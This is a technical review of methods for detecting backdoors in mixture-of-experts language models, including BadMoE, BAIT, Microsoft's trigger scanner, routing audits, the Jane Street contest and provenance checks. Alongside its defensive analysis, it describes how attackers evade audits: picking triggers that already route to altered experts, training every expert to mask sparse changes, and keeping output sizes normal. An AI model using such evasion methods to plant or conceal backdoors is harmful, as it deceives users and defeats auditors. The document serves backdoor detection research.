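Wang and colleagues ran BAIT on Mixtral and OLMoE for three tasks. The six backdoored models scored between 0.750 and 0.829, too low for BAIT to flag any of them. A threshold low enough to catch even one would also flag two clean OLMoE models, which scored 0.840 and 0.863. On Mixtral, the backdoored model scored higher than its clean counterpart on every task, but only by 0.03 to 0.08.

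Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the backdoor sitting in seldom-used experts and responding only to its trigger. On two of the tasks, the explanation may be simpler: the attacker's response is a one-word label, which gives BAIT almost no sequence to follow. This can't explain the failure on the insult task, where the response is a full sentence. But the comparison includes no other attacks on the same models, so it doesn't show that the choice of experts defeated BAIT.

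BAIT also misses some backdoors in dense models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it on models trained to repeat a hostile phrase. It detected about 92% of these models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third.

### A contest on three large models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three large language models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the models' configuration matches that of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants received the full weights and an interface for chatting with the models and reading their internal activations. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the backdoors.

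According to the organisers' closing update, relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the backdoor in a small warm-up model. Three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. Kruger (2026) had claimed in March, in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, to have solved all three large models, but the update does not support this.

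*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes how easily prompting produced false leads. Harmless changes to the first model's instructions repeatedly made it write less secure password checks, but this was not the planted behaviour. The best candidate for the second model also worked on the first. The organisers reported false positives from other entrants too. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant reports partial success with weight-based methods, after getting no useful results from prompting or activations.

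Nothing indicates that Jane Street tied the backdoors to particular experts, so the contest provides little evidence about routing. It does show that an unknown trigger can be very hard to find in a large mixture-of-experts model, even for people who can compare its weights with those of the public original.

### Routing records without a reference

An auditor who has the weights can count how often each expert runs. Wang and colleagues tried this on 800 film-review inputs that all contained the trigger, far more than a real auditor could expect to have. The altered experts were still used less than the median for their layer, because the trigger adds only two tokens and the router sends the rest of the sentence to the same experts as before. Low usage doesn't identify the altered experts either, since half the experts in any layer are below the median.

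A common way to summarise routing loses even more of the evidence. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) defines a prompt's routing signature as each expert's share of the selections in its layer:

$$s_{\ell,e}(x) = \frac{A_{\ell,e}(x)}{\sum_{e'} A_{\ell,e'}(x)}$$

Here $A_{\ell,e}(x)$ is the number of times layer ℓ selects expert e for prompt x. For a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, the signature is a list of 1,024 numbers. This makes prompts easy to compare but omits which token went to which expert.

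An auditor who keeps the routing choices for every token would still see little sign of BadMoE. Wang and colleagues put the trigger into 600 news articles for each model and checked whether at least one of its tokens reached an expert that the attack alters. After the backdoor training, this happened in every article. Before the training, it had already happened in all 600 articles on Mixtral and OLMoE and in 593 on DeepSeek-MoE. The attacker had searched for trigger words that the model already sent to those experts, so their routing is normal.

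An auditor can also group similar vectors inside the model to see whether triggered inputs form their own cluster. Wang and colleagues tested this on streams of mixed inputs. The method failed when 1% to 5% of the inputs had the trigger and became reliable from 10%. Zhang and colleagues' monitor for Load Hijack also needs an attacker who uses the backdoor often, since it missed traffic in which 10% of the prompts had the trigger.

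### Searching the weights for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It requires the model files, but not a clean copy, further training or knowledge of the attacker's aim. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and collects its output under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then looks for strings that recur in this output.

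Each recurring string x becomes a candidate trigger. The scanner places it before a set P of ordinary prompts and computes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k \, T_k(x,p)$$

where $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are three terms and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ their weights. The first term is low when the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate, a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues found with real triggers. The second is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. The third is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its usual answer. The scanner tries out the ten candidates with the lowest totals and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough, for instance by making the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical.

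The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, one token of the trigger did so about half the time.

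All 47 backdoored models were dense. They had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi, Llama and OpenHermes families. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner applies to most GPT-like models, and the method doesn't require a dense network, since it uses only outputs and attention. Whether the scanner would find BadMoE is an open question. BadMoE trains the attention steps, so the telltale attention pattern might appear. But the attacker uses only about 20 poisoned examples, which may leave less text to leak, and a backdoor trained on film reviews might not respond to the scanner's general questions.

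The scanner is also likely to work less well on triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was a kind of topic. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This search was weaker than Microsoft's, with one setting instead of 510 and texts of at most 30 tokens, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail.

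An attacker can also adjust the training. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors do significantly worse when the attacker trains the backdoor more aggressively or more cautiously than usual. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each of their models until it stopped improving, but an attacker could stop earlier. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

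### Comparing a model with a trusted reference

The most demanding audit in the BadMoE paper assumes that the auditor has the clean checkpoint. Its results use a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every case a score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For m positive cases with scores $a_i$ and n negative cases with scores $b_j$,

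$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a tie counts as a half. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

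Wang and colleagues audited a Mixtral model with a backdoor for news classification, using 200 test prompts. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model the same way but without the poisoned examples. The auditor runs prompts through the suspect model and the original model and measures how much the router's probabilities differ, how often the selected experts differ, and how much the size of the experts' outputs differs. Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate clean prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms.

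The audit had to distinguish the backdoored model from the benignly fine-tuned one. In a separate test, it had to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones within the backdoored model.

| Task | Signal | AUROC | Caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored or benign model | Router probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Backdoored or benign model | Change of selected experts | 0.494 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
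| Backdoored or benign model | Expert output size | 0.883 | 55.0 | 1.0 |
| Backdoored or benign model | All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Triggered or clean input | All three combined | 0.576 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Only the size of the experts' outputs separated the two models well. Both router signals performed near chance, which is consistent with an attack that does not change the router's weights. The router's probabilities changed slightly more in the benign model. Combining the signals worked less well than using output size alone, because the router measurements added mostly noise.

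Each percentage is a share of the prompts given to one model. On 200 prompts, a rate of 55.0% means 110 alarms for the backdoored model, compared with two for the benign one, so an auditor could easily tell these two models apart by counting alarms. But the experiment covers only one base model and one task. Benign fine-tuning on different data or for longer might change the experts' outputs as much as the backdoor did, and an attacker who knew about the detection method could train the altered experts to keep their outputs at a normal size. A convincing test of the method would need many backdoored and benign models.

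### Locating a change and judging it malicious

The reference also shows where the model has changed. When Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how much their weights or outputs differed from the original, the two altered experts ranked highest every time. This is expected for the weights, because BadMoE leaves all other experts untouched, so their weights are identical in the two checkpoints.

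An auditor can know which experts have changed without knowing why. Wang and colleagues compared the size of the weight changes in backdoored models with those from matched benign fine-tuning. The median ratio was 1.001, and the backdoor produced the larger change in three of six settings. Twenty poisoned examples among 2,000 barely affect how far the weights move. The models differ in what the new weights do when the trigger is present, and an auditor can learn almost nothing about that from the size of the changes.

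In one respect, this comparison makes the auditor's task harder than it would be in practice. The benign models had the same parts trained as the backdoored ones, including the two rarely used experts. An honest developer would have little reason to train only those two experts, both in a single layer, and leave the other 254 in Mixtral unchanged. That pattern would be suspicious whatever the size of the changes, and the auditor could ask the publisher to explain it.

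The attacker can remove the clue by training every expert, which barely weakened the attack on the insult task. The checkpoint then looks like an ordinary fine-tuned one. Looking for sparse changes therefore helps to catch only attackers who keep the alteration small.

### A million requests

Detecting triggered inputs in a running service is harder than auditing a checkpoint once, because almost all inputs are innocent. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 contain the trigger, and uses the combined audit signal. At 9% detection, it catches 9 of the 100. At 5% false alarms, it also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 clean requests. If π is the share of triggered requests, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

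$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.09}{0.0001 \times 0.09 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.00018$$

or about one in 5,600. A better detection rate alone would not rescue the method. If it caught all 100 triggered requests, there would still be 500 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at the present detection rate, the service could afford only nine false alarms in the whole million.

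Grouping the alarms by user is of limited help. A user who sent 100 triggered requests would cause nine alarms on average, compared with five for an ordinary user who sent 100 requests. If alarms were independent, about 6% of such ordinary users would cause nine or more by chance.

Detectors that don't depend on routing have done much better on this task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUROC for detecting triggered inputs in backdoored language models, including 0.987 to 0.992 in one set of tests. It also reports perfect detection on a model trained to evade detectors that examine internal vectors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers on internal vectors with an AUROC above 0.99, some built without any example of the trigger. It treats finding a trigger and detecting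 when it takes effect as separate problems.

These figures are not directly comparable with BadMoE's 0.576, because the models and backdoors differ, and nobody appears to have run either method on a BadMoE model. There is some reason to expect both methods to beat the routing signals, because triggered and clean prompts separate clearly from layer 13 onwards in Wang and colleagues' plots of Mixtral's internal vectors. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm when triggers are this rare. A detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would give 95 catches and about 10,000 false alarms in the million requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

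A test that detects a backdoor also may not identify the part of the model that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied dense-style trigger behaviour in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, so an auditor who disabled only those features could leave the backdoor working.

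### Routing logs and privacy

Token-by-token routing records are the most detailed evidence an auditor can get from sparse models, but they also reveal what users wrote. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from only the list of selected experts. They used gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. On sequences of 32 tokens, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%.

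The amount of information in the log makes this less surprising. Each layer chooses one of 35,960 possible sets of four experts, which can carry about 15.1 bits, so 24 layers can carry at most 363 bits per token. The layers' entropies, measured from actual use, add up to 206 bits. The true information content is lower because the layers' choices overlap, but identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits.

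Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should protect expert selections as carefully as the text. A service could not hand its routing logs to an outside auditor as anonymous technical data, and storing them for a later investigation means storing users' prompts in another form. Random errors in the log made the decoder less accurate but did not stop it from recovering text. However, the decoder saw all 24 layers and learned from the same model's routing, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not test long texts or transfer to other models.

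Usage totals reveal less about individual prompts, but they still carry some risk. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) argues that a model's pattern of expert use is a fingerprint of its fine-tuning data, and that outsiders can recover this pattern through ordinary queries. It warns that attackers could use the pattern to choose dormant experts for a backdoor. This would mostly help attackers who lack the weights, and they would still need a way to alter the experts.

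An auditor who has the weights and may read the prompts can learn how the model routes text without the operator's log, because rerunning the prompts gives nearly the same choices of experts. The log is useful when it differs from the rerun. If a service claims standard inference but its log shows triggered requests going to experts that the model's own router would not select, an outside rule like BadSwitch's could be responsible. A few mismatches would not prove this, since rounding can change the selection when experts' scores are close. A dishonest operator could also falsify the log.

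### Checksums and provenance records

Comparing checksums can reveal some tampering without running the model. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and with a secure method, any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. If a downloaded copy of Mixtral has the checksum that its developer published, no republisher has altered the weights. This comparison would expose BadMoE in a copy presented as the original, however well the attacker chose the experts and the trigger.

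A match shows only that two files are identical. If someone poisoned the training data before the release, the official file contains the backdoor and passes the check. A mismatch is no evidence of a backdoor in a model openly published as an improved version, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

Separate checksums for each expert, router and attention layer would let the auditor see which parts of the model had changed. In a BadMoE model, they would show changes in two experts and the attention layers and confirm that the routers are original. In a Load Hijack model, they would show changes only in the routers. This method locates the alteration as reliably as the weight comparison and requires only a published list of checksums, but it also can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless change.

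A provenance record is meant to explain the change by listing who produced the model, from which checkpoint, with what data and by what training. A digital signature can prove that the record came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has edited it since, but an attacker can sign a false record. A signed record still gives users someone to hold responsible and auditors claims to test. If it includes the data, auditors can search for a repeated phrase that always comes with the same answer. If the attacker has left the poisoned examples out of the record, repeating the training should produce a model without the backdoor, though small numerical differences between runs would make the weights hard to compare exactly.

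Ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code hidden in model files, which Microsoft distinguishes from poisoned weights. Microsoft calls for protecting models' integrity from development through deployment. For mixture-of-experts models, that protection has to cover the serving software and its settings. An operator's rule can redirect triggered tokens even when the weights are genuine, and in Zou and colleagues' image models the backdoor takes effect only with the publisher's capacity settings. A customer using the model through an online service can't compute a checksum of the weights in use and has to trust the operator or an outside inspection.

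Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's provenance and integrity before using it, but they don't test either check against BadMoE. The checks would almost certainly expose a backdoored model presented as an exact copy of the original. An openly modified model is harder to assess, because the checks can confirm that someone changed the experts, and perhaps who did it, but the auditor still has to find out what the changed experts do.
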